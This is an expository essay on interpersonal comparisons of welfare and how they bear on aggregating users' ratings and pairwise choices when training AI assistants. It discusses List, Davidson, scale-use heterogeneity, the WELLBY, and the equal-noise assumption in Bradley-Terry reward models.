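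Now suppose Ben is less expressive than Ana and needs twice the gain to produce the same score. His score of 6 then means that diagrams do twice as much for him as brief answers do for her. Plain long answers do two thirds as much for him as diagrams, which is four thirds of what brief answers do for Ana, so long answers have the higher total. This is the colleague's doubled version of Ben's utilities, and it fits every choice and score the developer has recorded. More generally, List says that anyone who multiplies one person's utilities by 10 must also divide by 10 the rate at which that person's welfare turns into the proxy. He adds that an opponent of comparisons would ask why we shouldn't do both.

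The consistency condition doesn't detect Ben's lack of expression. If his face never moved, the proxy would fail, because the camera would register no difference between styles that he ranks differently. But if Ben needs twice the welfare gain to reach each score, his scores still put the styles in the right order, and they fit the same curve once the developer doubles his unit.

### When no two readings match

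The developer could calculate an exact ratio because one of Ben's scores equalled one of Ana's. List does not work out what happens when no scores match, although he notes that the argument needs "a sufficiently large subset" of the evidence he describes. His definitions imply that without a match, the ratio can remain undetermined even if one accepts the same-conversion assumption.

Suppose Ben's switch from brief answers to diagrams scores 7 instead of 6, and everything else stays the same. Ana's score of 6 now falls between Ben's scores of 5 and 7. Because the rule is increasing, Ana's gain must be more than 1 but less than 1.5 times Ben's gain from plain long answers, and any ratio in that range fits the evidence.

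This is enough to choose a default for Ana and Ben alone, since her gain is larger than his loss at every ratio in the range. It may not be enough for a larger group. With four users like Ana and five like Ben, brief answers have the higher total only if her gain is more than 1.25 times his loss, and the developer cannot tell from the evidence whether it is. The developer could narrow the range by finding another change in Ben's situation with a score closer to 6. Assuming an exact shape for ψ could also fix the ratio, but the developer would have to defend that shape separately.

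Economists have studied what a planner can do with incomplete comparisons of welfare. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, defines rankings of people's gains that may leave some pairs unranked. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even rough comparisons of this kind can rule out many of the options that remain when a planner makes none. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, few people would deny that Zara is better off. Pivato thinks comparisons this crude are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the fabulously rich to the abjectly poor. He also accepts that when two people live in similar circumstances and score similarly on every measure, it may be impossible to say which is happier. A developer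 choosing between styles of answer is usually closer to this second situation.

### Whether hidden differences are gratuitous

List describes three attitudes to the same-conversion assumption. A *realist* holds that it is true, perhaps because welfare just is some bodily state, or corresponds to that state in the same way in everyone. Equal readings of the state would then indicate equal welfare. But if Jevons was right, observation cannot establish this, because the utility-monster hypothesis would fit the same readings.

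Everyday agreement about whose preference is stronger may not support the realist. Narens and Luce (1983), in *Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, observe that two people in close contact increasingly agree about this, and suspect that this is why people believe they can compare utilities. But they also demonstrate mechanisms that would bring two people into complete agreement without making their utilities truly comparable. If they are right, Ana and Ben could agree that she has more at stake without learning anything about the relative size of their gains.

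The *pragmatic* attitude treats the assumption as good scientific method. Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people behave similarly in every relevant observable respect, then supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". Waldner argued similarly in 1972 that we should not postulate differences without a reason. List partly agrees with them, accepting the same-conversion assumption as a principle of parsimony as long as it fits the evidence. He compares it to the conventions that settle translation and does not defend it on moral grounds. In his account, normative judgement enters separately, through anchor states, to which a developer assigns the same welfare value for everyone.

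Harsanyi's principle concerns people who are alike in every relevant respect, and Ana and Ben are not. Harsanyi also extended the principle to people who differ, as the philosopher Donald Davidson reconstructs in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (2004; similar version published in 1986). Researchers would find the variables on which people's mental states depend, such as taste, sensitivity and training, and then state one general law relating everyone's utility to all of them, whereas a developer with a camera has only one variable.

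Parsimony may also not favour the same-conversion assumption when people's readings differ. Suppose the camera gives Ben lower scores than Ana for every comparable improvement in the assistant. The developer could explain this by assuming either that Ben gains less and his face expresses gains as hers does, or that he gains as much and shows it less. Each explanation assumes one hidden difference, the first in welfare and the second in expressiveness.

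### Davidson's reply

People who take the *sceptical* attitude reject the assumption because they think science gives no reason to make any comparison. List takes this formulation from Davidson, who accepts that we should treat two unobservable things as the same if all the possible evidence for them is the same, but only when there is evidence for such things. We have evidence for people's beliefs because beliefs help to explain what people do, and a different belief would not explain the same action. Davidson denies that comparisons of utility between people explain anything in this way.

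He tests the point on Harsanyi's example of a worker who accepts lower wages than another for the same job. Harsanyi's explanation is that the first worker is more robust, so the labour is less of a burden to him. But multiplying either worker's utilities by any positive number leaves the explanation as good as before. An observer can still predict the wages at which each will work and learn that robust people tend to accept lower ones. These predictions depend only on how each worker weighs labour against pay, not on whether the labour is less of a burden to one than to the other.

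Davidson makes the same objection to Waldner's proposal to use the smallest improvement a person can notice as a unit. Suppose that, for each person separately, counting noticeable steps gives the same relative gains as choices among lotteries do. The count would then be a proxy for changes that meets the consistency condition, and Waldner thought this would justify treating one step as equally valuable to everyone. Davidson replies that nothing has shown the steps to be equal between people, and that assuming they are would explain nothing new.

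Harsanyi asks why anyone should assign different utilities to two people in the same circumstances. Davidson answers that there is no motive for choosing at all, except for someone who wants to judge merit or fairness or to recommend a policy, and he regards that person as making a normative judgement.

Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, develops the objection by distinguishing three theories about two people who behave identically. The first is that their preferences are equally strong, and the second is that there is a hidden difference. The third, neutral theory is that the two have the same numbers, with no claim about whether the numbers compare. Harsanyi argues for equal strength over a hidden difference, but Rossi argues that the neutral theory is more parsimonious still, because it postulates the least and explains behaviour equally well. He admits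 that intuitions may conflict here, and claims only that parsimony gives no conclusive reason to believe the comparison has a factual basis.

List can accept most of this, since he does not need the comparison to be a fact, and the neutral theory is useless to a developer who must choose a default. But this defence differs from Harsanyi's because it justifies the comparison by the need to make a decision, which is the case Davidson excepted. Rossi reaches the same conclusion about simplicity. He writes that a theory that allows comparisons does make decisions easier, but that we value this because it helps us reach fair or even-handed decisions, so the underlying justification is normative.

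Davidson himself thought that comparisons have a basis, because understanding other people at all already involves making them. To work out what Ben wants and believes, an interpreter has to start from their own values and standards of reasoning, and so has already placed Ben's desires in relation to their own. Davidson argues that nobody chooses this basis, so relying on it is not a normative judgement.

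Rossi objects that an interpreter must compare the strength of Ben's desires with each other, but not with anyone else's, to explain his behaviour. Ana could be right about everything about Ben that affects her predictions and still not know how his unit compares with hers. Davidson also says that he is not offering a method for hard cases, and the developer would need one to decide whether the loss is two thirds or four thirds of Ana's gain.

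### Guessing instead of stipulating

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that a question about welfare can be meaningful even if observation can't settle it. He treats other people's welfare as something to estimate from whatever evidence there is. He imagines choosing between two options, x and y, for five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x. He sides with the four until a messenger adds that x gives each of them a choice among 1,001 toys where y gives 1,000, while the fifth child will die painfully under x and recover under y. Pearce then switches to y because his estimate of what the options would be like for each child has changed, even though no child's ranking has.

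A developer who followed Pearce would assign a probability to each possibility, rather than stipulate that Ben's face works like Ana's, and would update it as evidence came in. The example of the children shows how persuasive this can be when the stakes differ greatly. But the two hypotheses about Ben's expressiveness predict the same choices and scores, so those observations cannot change the odds between them. The developer's initial probabilities would then settle the comparison, as the same-conversion assumption did.

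The developer would also still need a common unit for averaging over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ben needs twice the gain to produce any given score, and a 40% chance that his face works like Ana's. If the developer sets Ana's gain at 1 under both hypotheses, Ben's expected loss from brief answers is

0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 1.07,

so long answers are better. If the developer sets Ben's loss at 1 instead, Ana's gain is three quarters under the first hypothesis and 1.5 under the second, and its expected value is

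0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.05,

so brief answers are better. Probabilities alone do not tell the developer which person's gain to hold fixed.

### Adopting the assumption as equal treatment

The developer might stop appealing to parsimony and tell Ben that equal scores count equally because everyone should be treated equally. Robbins accepted a moral ground of this kind for assuming that equal incomes give equal satisfaction. Davidson's objection does not apply to this justification, because it does not present the comparison as part of an explanation. The justification also does not require a true ratio between Ana's gain and Ben's loss.

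What the developer can claim depends on why they assume the same conversion for everyone. If the assumption is true, the camera shows that brief answers do more for Ana than long ones do for Ben. If the developer adopts it because it is fair, the camera shows only whose gain the rule counts for more. Davidson gives the example of a woman choosing between two buyers for her house who have similar incomes. She infers from one buyer's willingness to pay more that he wants the house more, and she sells to him. Davidson argues that the strength of his desire is only an intermediate step, since she has in effect taken his willingness to pay as a reason to sell to him. The developer could similarly drop the word "welfare" and say that the assistant gives equal weight to equal scores. Davis, in *Interpretation of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, resists this division between fact and value and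 treats comparisons as both descriptive and value-laden. But a developer who agreed with Davis would still have to tell Ben which values are involved.

Ben's complaints would also depend on how the developer defends the assumption. If the developer appeals to parsimony, Ben needs some empirical reason to think that his face shows less than Ana's. If the developer appeals to fairness, Ben can ask whether giving equal weight to scores treats him equally. If he needs twice the gain in welfare to produce the same score, the rule counts his gains at half their size. When equal treatment means giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, the same-conversion assumption achieves it only if the assumption is true, so the moral argument depends on the realist's claim. The developer could instead mean that people who show the same signs should get the same consideration, whatever they feel. That rule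 doesn't depend on hidden facts, but Ben may doubt that it promotes his welfare.

Fairness also does not single out the same-conversion assumption. Davidson cites a proposal by the philosopher Frederic Schick to normalise everyone's utilities to the same range, such as 0 to 1, as a just way of treating people alike. If brief and plain long answers are the only options, Ana gains 1 from brief answers and Ben loses 1, so the two styles tie. With the camera and a common conversion rule, Ana's gain was 1.5 times Ben's loss. Schick's method gives them the same range and the other gives them the same conversion rule, so each treats them alike in one respect.

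The choice of proxy raises the same difficulty. Suppose the developer also measures how spontaneously Ana and Ben choose, and this proxy meets the consistency condition as well as the camera does. Ana's face may brighten more than Ben's, while Ben chooses more spontaneously than she does. A common rule for faces then favours brief answers, while a common rule for spontaneity favours long ones. Both procedures treat Ana and Ben alike, so the developer needs a further reason to prefer one, such as evidence that faces are a better guide to how much people gain.

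## Ratings and differences in how people use a scale

Developers often ask users for ratings. A rating out of 100 can serve as a proxy for a person's level of welfare. Rating two answers also shows how far apart the person places them, which choosing between them does not. A developer can add up everyone's ratings and pick the answer with the highest total. Whether that total compares people's gains correctly depends on *scale use*, which is how a person maps what they feel or judge onto the numbers.

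### Bold and cautious raters

The simplest model of scale use gives each person a straight line:

rᵢ(x) = sᵢ × wᵢ(x) + oᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the rating that person i gives to option x, and wᵢ(x) is that person's welfare with x. The *slope* sᵢ is the number of points the person adds for each unit of welfare. The *offset* oᵢ is the rating the person would give at zero welfare. When a developer compares two options, P and Q, the offset cancels out:

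rᵢ(P) − rᵢ(Q) = sᵢ × [wᵢ(P) − wᵢ(Q)]

Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than other people do has no extra influence on which option has the highest total. Extra influence comes from having ratings that rise more steeply with welfare, because each person's gain in welfare is multiplied by their slope when ratings are added up. Unless everyone has the same slope, adding up raw ratings can rank options differently from adding up welfare. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off also needs everyone to have the same offset, since identifying the worst-off requires comparing levels of welfare.

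Suppose Ana and Ben have each rated many of the assistant's answers. Ana rates P 20 points above Q, and her ratings have a standard deviation of 30, so they typically lie about 30 points from her average. Ben rates Q 3 points above P, and his standard deviation is only 2. On raw totals, P wins by 17 points. But 3 points is a lot for Ben, whose ratings vary so little. If the developer divides each person's gap by that person's standard deviation, Ana's preference for P becomes 20/30 ≈ 0.67 and Ben's preference for Q becomes 3/2 = 1.5, so Q wins.

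If ratings follow the straight-line model, the standard deviation of Ana's ratings is her slope times the standard deviation of her welfare, so dividing by it cancels the slope and leaves her welfare gain as a fraction of how much her welfare usually varies. This replaces the assumption that Ana and Ben have equal slopes with the assumption that their welfare varies equally. If Ana cares a great deal about the assistant's answers and Ben hardly cares, the method understates her welfare changes relative to his. A developer could still defend the method as fair treatment, like Schick's proposal to give everyone's utilities the same range.

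P gives the higher total welfare if Ana's slope is less than 20/3 (about 6.7) times Ben's. Her ratings are 15 times as spread out as his. If her welfare varies k times as much as his, her slope is 15/k times his, so Q gives the higher total when k is below 2.25. The developer therefore needs to know whether Ana's welfare varies more than 2.25 times as much as Ben's, but their ratings are consistent with either answer.

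### Ratings from 1,500 people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings that can be used to study such differences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer by placing a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

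Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer one answer to another. They acknowledge that slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. But rankings avoid differences in how people use a scale only by discarding the strength of their preferences.

PRISM also shows why a standard deviation is an unreliable measure of how someone uses a scale. After the first round, each participant continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two of its answers at a time. These answers were more alike than those in the first round, and their scores were closer together. Someone who held long conversations could therefore have a smaller standard deviation than someone who held short ones, even if both felt the same about every answer and used the slider identically. Dividing by the standard deviation would then give unjustified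 extra weight to the differences between the first person's scores.

Random variation in the ratings is a further problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM participant who saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They also found that in 136 of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, the same person gave the two exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. If some of Ana's standard deviation of 30 is random variation, dividing by it reduces the weight of her real preferences.

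Removing inconsistent raters can change the average rating. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Asking people to rate the same thing twice also fails to detect steady differences between them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. If Ben's small movements of the slider are just as steady, a repeat test would show that he reliably rates Q 3 points above P, but not how much those 3 points mean to him.

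### Fitting a line for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, estimated a separate slope and offset for 1,394 PRISM participants. Raj first fitted a pooled reward model to the participants' preferences. The scores of such a model take their unit from the randomness in people's choices. Raj then fitted a line for each participant j:

rating = αⱼ × model score + βⱼ + error

Some participants gave as few as six ratings, which is too few for a reliable line. Raj therefore moved each person's estimates towards the average for all participants, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. The weight on a person's own slope was τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is how much slopes vary between people and V is the uncertainty in that person's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the final estimate is halfway between the person's own slope and the average.

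The table shows how well each method predicted ratings that Raj left out of the fitting. Error is root mean squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss in slider points.

| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores with no fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, moved towards the average | 23.33 | −8.58% |

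The improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj held back whole conversations instead of individual ratings. So people differ in ways that carry over from one conversation to the next, but a typical prediction is still off by more than 20 points.

Most of the improvement came from individual offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own. Adding individual slopes contributed about one more percentage point. The offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Offsets cancel when a developer compares options by adding up ratings over a fixed group, so most of what Raj corrected would not affect the choice. The small gain from slopes does not show that slopes are nearly equal. Correcting for slopes can reduce the average error over 1,394 people only slightly even if a few of them have very different slopes, and in a small group one such person can decide the result.

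Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English could predict a person's line. Only gender had a statistically reliable relationship, and only with the offset, where it explained less than 2% of the variation. A developer therefore couldn't replace individual lines with one correction per country or age group.

### Strong feelings or bold ratings

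Raj calls these differences calibration and distinguishes them from reasonable disagreement about content. This treats a steep line as a habit in how someone uses the slider, but the slope αⱼ relates a person's ratings to the reward model's scores, not to their welfare. Suppose Ana's fitted slope is five times Ben's. She may use more of the slider's range, or the answers may matter more to her. Ben may also have unusual tastes, in which case a model fitted to everyone's preferences predicts his ratings poorly and his line is flatter.

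More data about Ben could reveal unusual tastes. A developer could fit a model to his preferences alone and see whether it predicts his ratings better. But the developer cannot tell from ratings whether a person feels strongly or moves the slider further for the same feeling, just as the camera's scores could not show whether Ben gained less or was less expressive. Doubling Ana's slope and halving her gains would leave every rating, and so the prediction error, the same.

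A developer could use Raj's lines to support either hypothesis. The developer could predict the ratings Ana and Ben would give to a new answer and add them. Ana's steeper slope then gives her more influence, as it should if the answers matter more to her. Alternatively, the developer could divide each person's ratings by their fitted slope before adding them, which is right if Ana only uses the slider more boldly. The fall in prediction error is no reason to prefer either method.

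### Rankings of average happiness

Happiness researchers have faced the same problem with much larger surveys. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions for treating such answers as comparable quantities. Each one-point step must represent an equal change in feeling, and each point must mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

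Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that surveys cannot even show which of two groups is happier on average without strong assumptions. Many surveys offer only a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who give the same answer could differ greatly in how happy they are. Without an assumption about how happiness varies within each answer, researchers can tell which group has the higher average only under extreme conditions. These require, among other things, that nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest answer and nobody in the other group chooses the highest.

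Researchers usually assume that happiness within each group follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose group A then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group A appears happier. But the survey answers fix only the order of people's happiness, so a critic may replace every value h with eʰ, which keeps everyone in the same order. For a normal distribution, this changes the average to

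e^(mean + variance/2),

which is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48 for group A and e^1.52 ≈ 4.57 for group B. Group B now appears happier, because the new scale stretches differences at the top, where group B has more people.

Bond and Lang show that some conversion of this type can reverse the ranking whenever the two groups' standard deviations differ. They reversed nine well-known results, including findings about marriage, disability and national income. In the version published the next year, they describe the conversions they used as plausible (Bond and Lang, 2019).

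These reversals occur even when the same conversion is applied to everyone, so, as with the camera's readings, a common rule is not enough to justify averaging. Bond and Lang also tested whether groups use the scale in the same way. With three possible answers, researchers can't tell whether women are less happy than men or have higher standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more, researchers who assume the shape of the distribution can test whether two groups place the boundaries between answers at the same points. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis of shared boundaries in every case they tested.

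Their test could still miss the uniform difference in sensitivity that Jevons described, which is the difference that matters most for adding up people's welfare. The test sets the lowest two boundaries at 0 and 1 for every group and checks whether the remaining boundaries match. If one group felt everything ten times as strongly as another and also placed its boundaries ten times as far apart, the test would show no difference.

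### Ratings and later behaviour

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, defend ratings by showing that they predict what people do. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades, with about 700,000 observations. They tested whether people's ratings of satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital by the following year. In nine of the twelve combinations of country and outcome, the single rating predicted better than a set of variables that included income, education and marital status. In the British job data, though, the rating accounted for only 4.4% of the variation, compared with 2.0% for the other variables.

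The relationship was also close to a straight line, so each point of lost satisfaction went with roughly the same increase in the chance of leaving. People would be unlikely to produce this pattern if they chose their numbers haphazardly. The pattern also makes strongly curved conversions like Bond and Lang's less plausible, provided that the chance of leaving rises in a roughly straight line as welfare falls. If that relationship is curved, a curve in people's scale use could cancel it out. The essay *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close ratings come to having equal steps, not whether the steps are exactly equal, and Kaiser and Oswald's results are useful evidence on that question.

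These findings are much weaker evidence that one person's point equals another's. The main estimates compare each person with that person's own average over the years, which removes the offsets, and then average the result over everyone. That average would hide the difference between Ana, who quits her job after a one-point fall in satisfaction, and Ben, who stays until his has fallen by three. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests examining whether the link between ratings and behaviour differs between men and women or between age groups. Even if it did, the reason would be unclear. Ana's point might stand for a larger loss of welfare, or she might find it easier to get another job. A researcher who used quitting to correct for scale use would have to assume that an equal loss of welfare makes everyone equally likely to quit.

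### Response times and calibration questions

Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use the time people take to answer to study how happiness varies within a response category. Bond and Lang's reversals depend on this variation. People tend to respond faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, just as they name the longer of two lines faster when the difference is large. If two people both choose "very happy", the faster one is therefore probably further above the boundary. Liu and Netzer confirmed the effect in an online survey. They rejected the usual assumptions about the distribution of happiness in some cases, but found that the evidence broadly supported conclusions from the standard methods.

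A developer who used response times to compare Ana with Ben would have to assume that distance from a boundary affects their speed in the same way. The developer could correct for Ana being a faster reader by timing her on unrelated questions. But if strong feelings speed her up more than they speed Ben up, she will seem to feel more strongly than she does. The method also measures only how far each person is from their own boundaries, which Ana and Ben may place differently.

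Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, add calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. The researcher attributes any differences in people's ratings on these questions to scale use. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found large differences in scale use, which were related to demographic characteristics. Raj found almost no such relationship in PRISM. However, PRISM participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts, so Raj's lines separate scale use from differences in what people had seen less cleanly than calibration questions do.

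Suppose the developer asks Ana and Ben to rate how dark various grey squares are. From the lightest square to the darkest, Ana's ratings rise by 60 points and Ben's by 20, so her slope for darkness is three times his. If the same ratio holds when they rate the assistant, her 20-point preference for P is worth about 6.7 of Ben's points. That is more than his 3-point preference for Q, so P has the higher total. If her slope for darkness had been ten times his, her preference would be worth 2 of his points, and Q would have the higher total.

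This improves on dividing by the standard deviation, because Ana and Ben have rated the same squares. But the developer now has to assume that a square looks equally dark to both of them, and that the ratio of their slopes is the same for darkness as for welfare. Ben might use the whole scale for squares, where a rating can be right or wrong, and be more reserved about how much an answer helped him. Asking about several unrelated subjects would show whether the ratio is stable. A direct test would require a feeling that the developer already knew to be equally strong in Ana and Ben, and none of those questions could include one.

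### A point of life satisfaction as public policy

The British government has adopted an explicit rule for adding up such ratings. Its unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, which the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* defines as a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a policy raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 each year.

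That remains the published value. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), Reeves referred to the 2021 document and to a new edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing public spending, but gave no new figure.

The comparison between one person's welfare and another's comes from the assumption of equal slopes, not from the £13,000 figure. If the Treasury doubled that figure, the benefits to Ana and Ben would both double, and only their value relative to the policy's cost would change. The Treasury states the assumption when it notes that studies of this type typically treat steps along the scale as equal and assume that the difference in utility for a one-point change "is the same for everybody".

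The Treasury's reasons for its method are partly practical. In *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, it takes the lower end of the range from the value it already placed on a year of good health, and the upper end from academic estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. Its criteria for a method include being easy to adopt, not disadvantaging particular groups, and being consistent with published evidence. Meeting these criteria can justify choosing a rule, but it doesn't show that Ana's point and Ben's point represent the same amount of welfare.

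The assumption is less demanding for a large population than for two people. If sᵢ is each person's slope and gᵢ their gain in welfare, then

average change in rating = (average slope × average gain) + covariance of slope and gain.

If slopes are unrelated to how much people gain, the covariance is zero and the average rating rises whenever average welfare does, even if slopes vary widely. Analysts therefore don't need everyone to use the scale identically, as long as people with steep slopes are not concentrated among those who gain or those who lose. They also need each person to keep using the scale the same way over time, and someone who adapts to hardship may not.

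The assistant's developer would have to check whether people who prefer brief answers also tend to give more extreme ratings. If they do, average ratings could favour brief answers even when long ones do more for users overall. The risk is greatest when the gains and losses nearly balance, because even a small covariance between preference and scale use can then change the result.

### AI systems that combine predicted ratings

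*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system with an explicit social welfare function. Members of a group wrote their opinions on a political or moral question, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would approve of each statement. A welfare function combined these predictions into one score per statement, and the system chose the highest-scoring statement. The researchers could change the function to give more weight to whoever approved least.

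The system could add up or compare these predictions only by treating a given level of predicted approval as equal for everyone. A written opinion contains little information about how its author uses a rating scale. If Ana and Ben wrote similar opinions, the system would predict similar approval for both, even if Ana tended to give extreme ratings and Ben moderate ones. This removes some of the effect of how each person uses the scale, but it also removes real differences in how much they care.

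Kirk and colleagues applied a similar idea to choosing between existing language models. They imagined a small group picking a model for a whole population, and measured the population's "welfare" by its average rating of that model. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a model with a low average rating. Groups of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the American sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off with the models the white groups chose. That last finding compares non-white participants' average ratings under the two ways of choosing, so it does not require comparing their points with white participants' points. It does assume equal slopes among the non-white participants.

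Kirk and colleagues also used a second measure of welfare, the probability that a participant would rate the model highest among those shown in the first round. This measure gives a person who slightly prefers a model as much weight as one who strongly prefers it. For Ana and Ben, P and Q would tie. In the American sample, the best model on this measure had a probability of only 45%.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a voting rule instead of adding up approval. Their system also drafted group statements and predicted what each person would think of them, but it turned the predictions into rankings and combined these with the voting rule. Voting rules need no assumption about slopes, but they ignore how strongly people feel, and Arrow's theorem implies that no such rule can meet all of his conditions.

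More recent work has focused on predicting individuals more accurately. Raj reports that P-GenRM, a system that groups users with similar preferences, reduced prediction error by 8.13% in the test that held back whole conversations, compared with 5.88% for Raj's own method. Raj also used the individual lines to relabel the preference data and trained new language models on it. One model's agreement with the choices of people whose data it had not seen rose by about 13 percentage points. Correcting for individual lines can therefore affect what a trained model learns to prefer. But Raj's test counts how often the model agrees with each person's own choices, so a model could score equally well whether it sided with Ana or with Ben when they disagreed.

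## Pairwise choices and the common unit in preference training

Developers who train language models on human feedback mostly ask annotators to choose between two answers instead of rating each one, so Ana can't give a more extreme rating than Ben for the same feeling. But when people judge similar pairs many times, a developer can see how consistently they pick one kind of answer, and the standard formula for training a reward model converts that consistency into a strength of preference. Developers can use these strengths to compare Ana's gains with Ben's only if consistency reflects welfare in the same way for both.

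### Choice frequencies and noise

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each person has a utility for each answer and that a random error disturbs it whenever they choose. They pick whichever answer has the higher utility after the error. For one common distribution of errors, the chance that person i chooses x over y is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] / τᵢ)).

The *noise term* τᵢ measures how large the person's errors are. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the two utilities are equal and flattens as it approaches 0% or 100%. Its inverse is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives

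log-odds = [uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] / τᵢ.

Suppose Ana picks brief answers over long ones 90% of the time, and Ben picks long ones 80% of the time.

| | Choice frequency | Log-odds | Stake if both have noise 1 | Stake if Ben's noise is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, for brief | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Ben, for long | 80% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

If Ana's and Ben's choices are equally noisy, Ana has more at stake and brief answers have the higher total utility. Long answers have the higher total once Ben's noise is more than about 1.58 times Ana's, for example if it is twice hers, because he then has more at stake. Observing more choices cannot show whether his noise is above that threshold, because doubling both his utilities and his noise leaves all his choice frequencies unchanged.

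In List's terms, choice frequency is a proxy for changes in welfare, and giving everyone the same τ is the same-conversion assumption. The Bradley-Terry model also specifies the exact shape of the conversion, a logistic curve. With the camera, the developer could calculate a ratio only when one of Ben's scores matched one of Ana's, but the logistic curve gives a ratio of 1.58 from two frequencies that don't match. Other shapes are possible, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that each leads to a different training objective. If errors followed a normal distribution, the same frequencies would give a ratio of 1.52, so for Ana and Ben the shape of the curve matters much less than the assumption of equal noise.

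Papers often make that assumption through their notation. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the formula with a noise term, then set that term to 1 for the rest of the paper "for simplicity". For a single annotator this only chooses a unit, but for many it also fixes how their units compare, which affects any average of their utilities. In a two-group example from *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), tripling the strength of one group's preferences reverses which option has the higher average utility, although nobody's choices change.

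### Just-noticeable differences

Economists proposed something close to the equal-noise assumption long before reward models existed. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested counting the smallest perceptible increase in pleasure as equal for everyone. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz applied a similar idea to group decisions in 1952. For each person, they counted the distinguishable levels of preference between two options, then added up the counts across people. More recently, Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa have defended weighting each person's utility in inverse proportion to the smallest difference that person notices.

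The logistic formula connects these proposals with preference training. Psychologists often define a *just-noticeable difference* as one that a person detects 75% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.10. Ana's preference for brief answers is two just-noticeable differences, and Ben's preference for long ones is about 1.26. Counting in these units gives the same comparison as assuming equal noise, because each person's just-noticeable difference is 1.10 times that person's noise term.

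Davidson's reply to Waldner applies here too: nothing has shown that one person's noticeable step is worth as much as another's. A more practical objection is that counting steps gives more weight to people who compare answers more carefully. Suppose Ana starts reading the answers more closely and the random error in her judgments halves. Her log-odds double to 4.39, so she picks brief answers almost 99% of the time, and her preference grows from two steps to four. Her influence on the total has doubled, even though she benefits from brief answers no more than before.

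Yew-Kwang Ng defended the method on ethical grounds in 1975, starting from the principle that a change is an improvement if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. The people who prefer the change may gain only slightly more than they can notice, while others may lose slightly less than they can notice. The principle therefore counts each person's threshold equally, and Ng used it to derive a sum of utilities measured in these units. Someone who doubts that thresholds are equally valuable has the same reason to doubt the principle.

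The comparison between people can also reappear in technical results about thresholds. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) considers a planner who must respect a preference only when each person's gain reaches their own threshold. The planner's ranking must then lie close to a weighted sum of utilities, but the limit on how far it can depart from that sum depends on the total of everyone's thresholds. The paper treats this as a drawback because adding thresholds requires comparing them between people.

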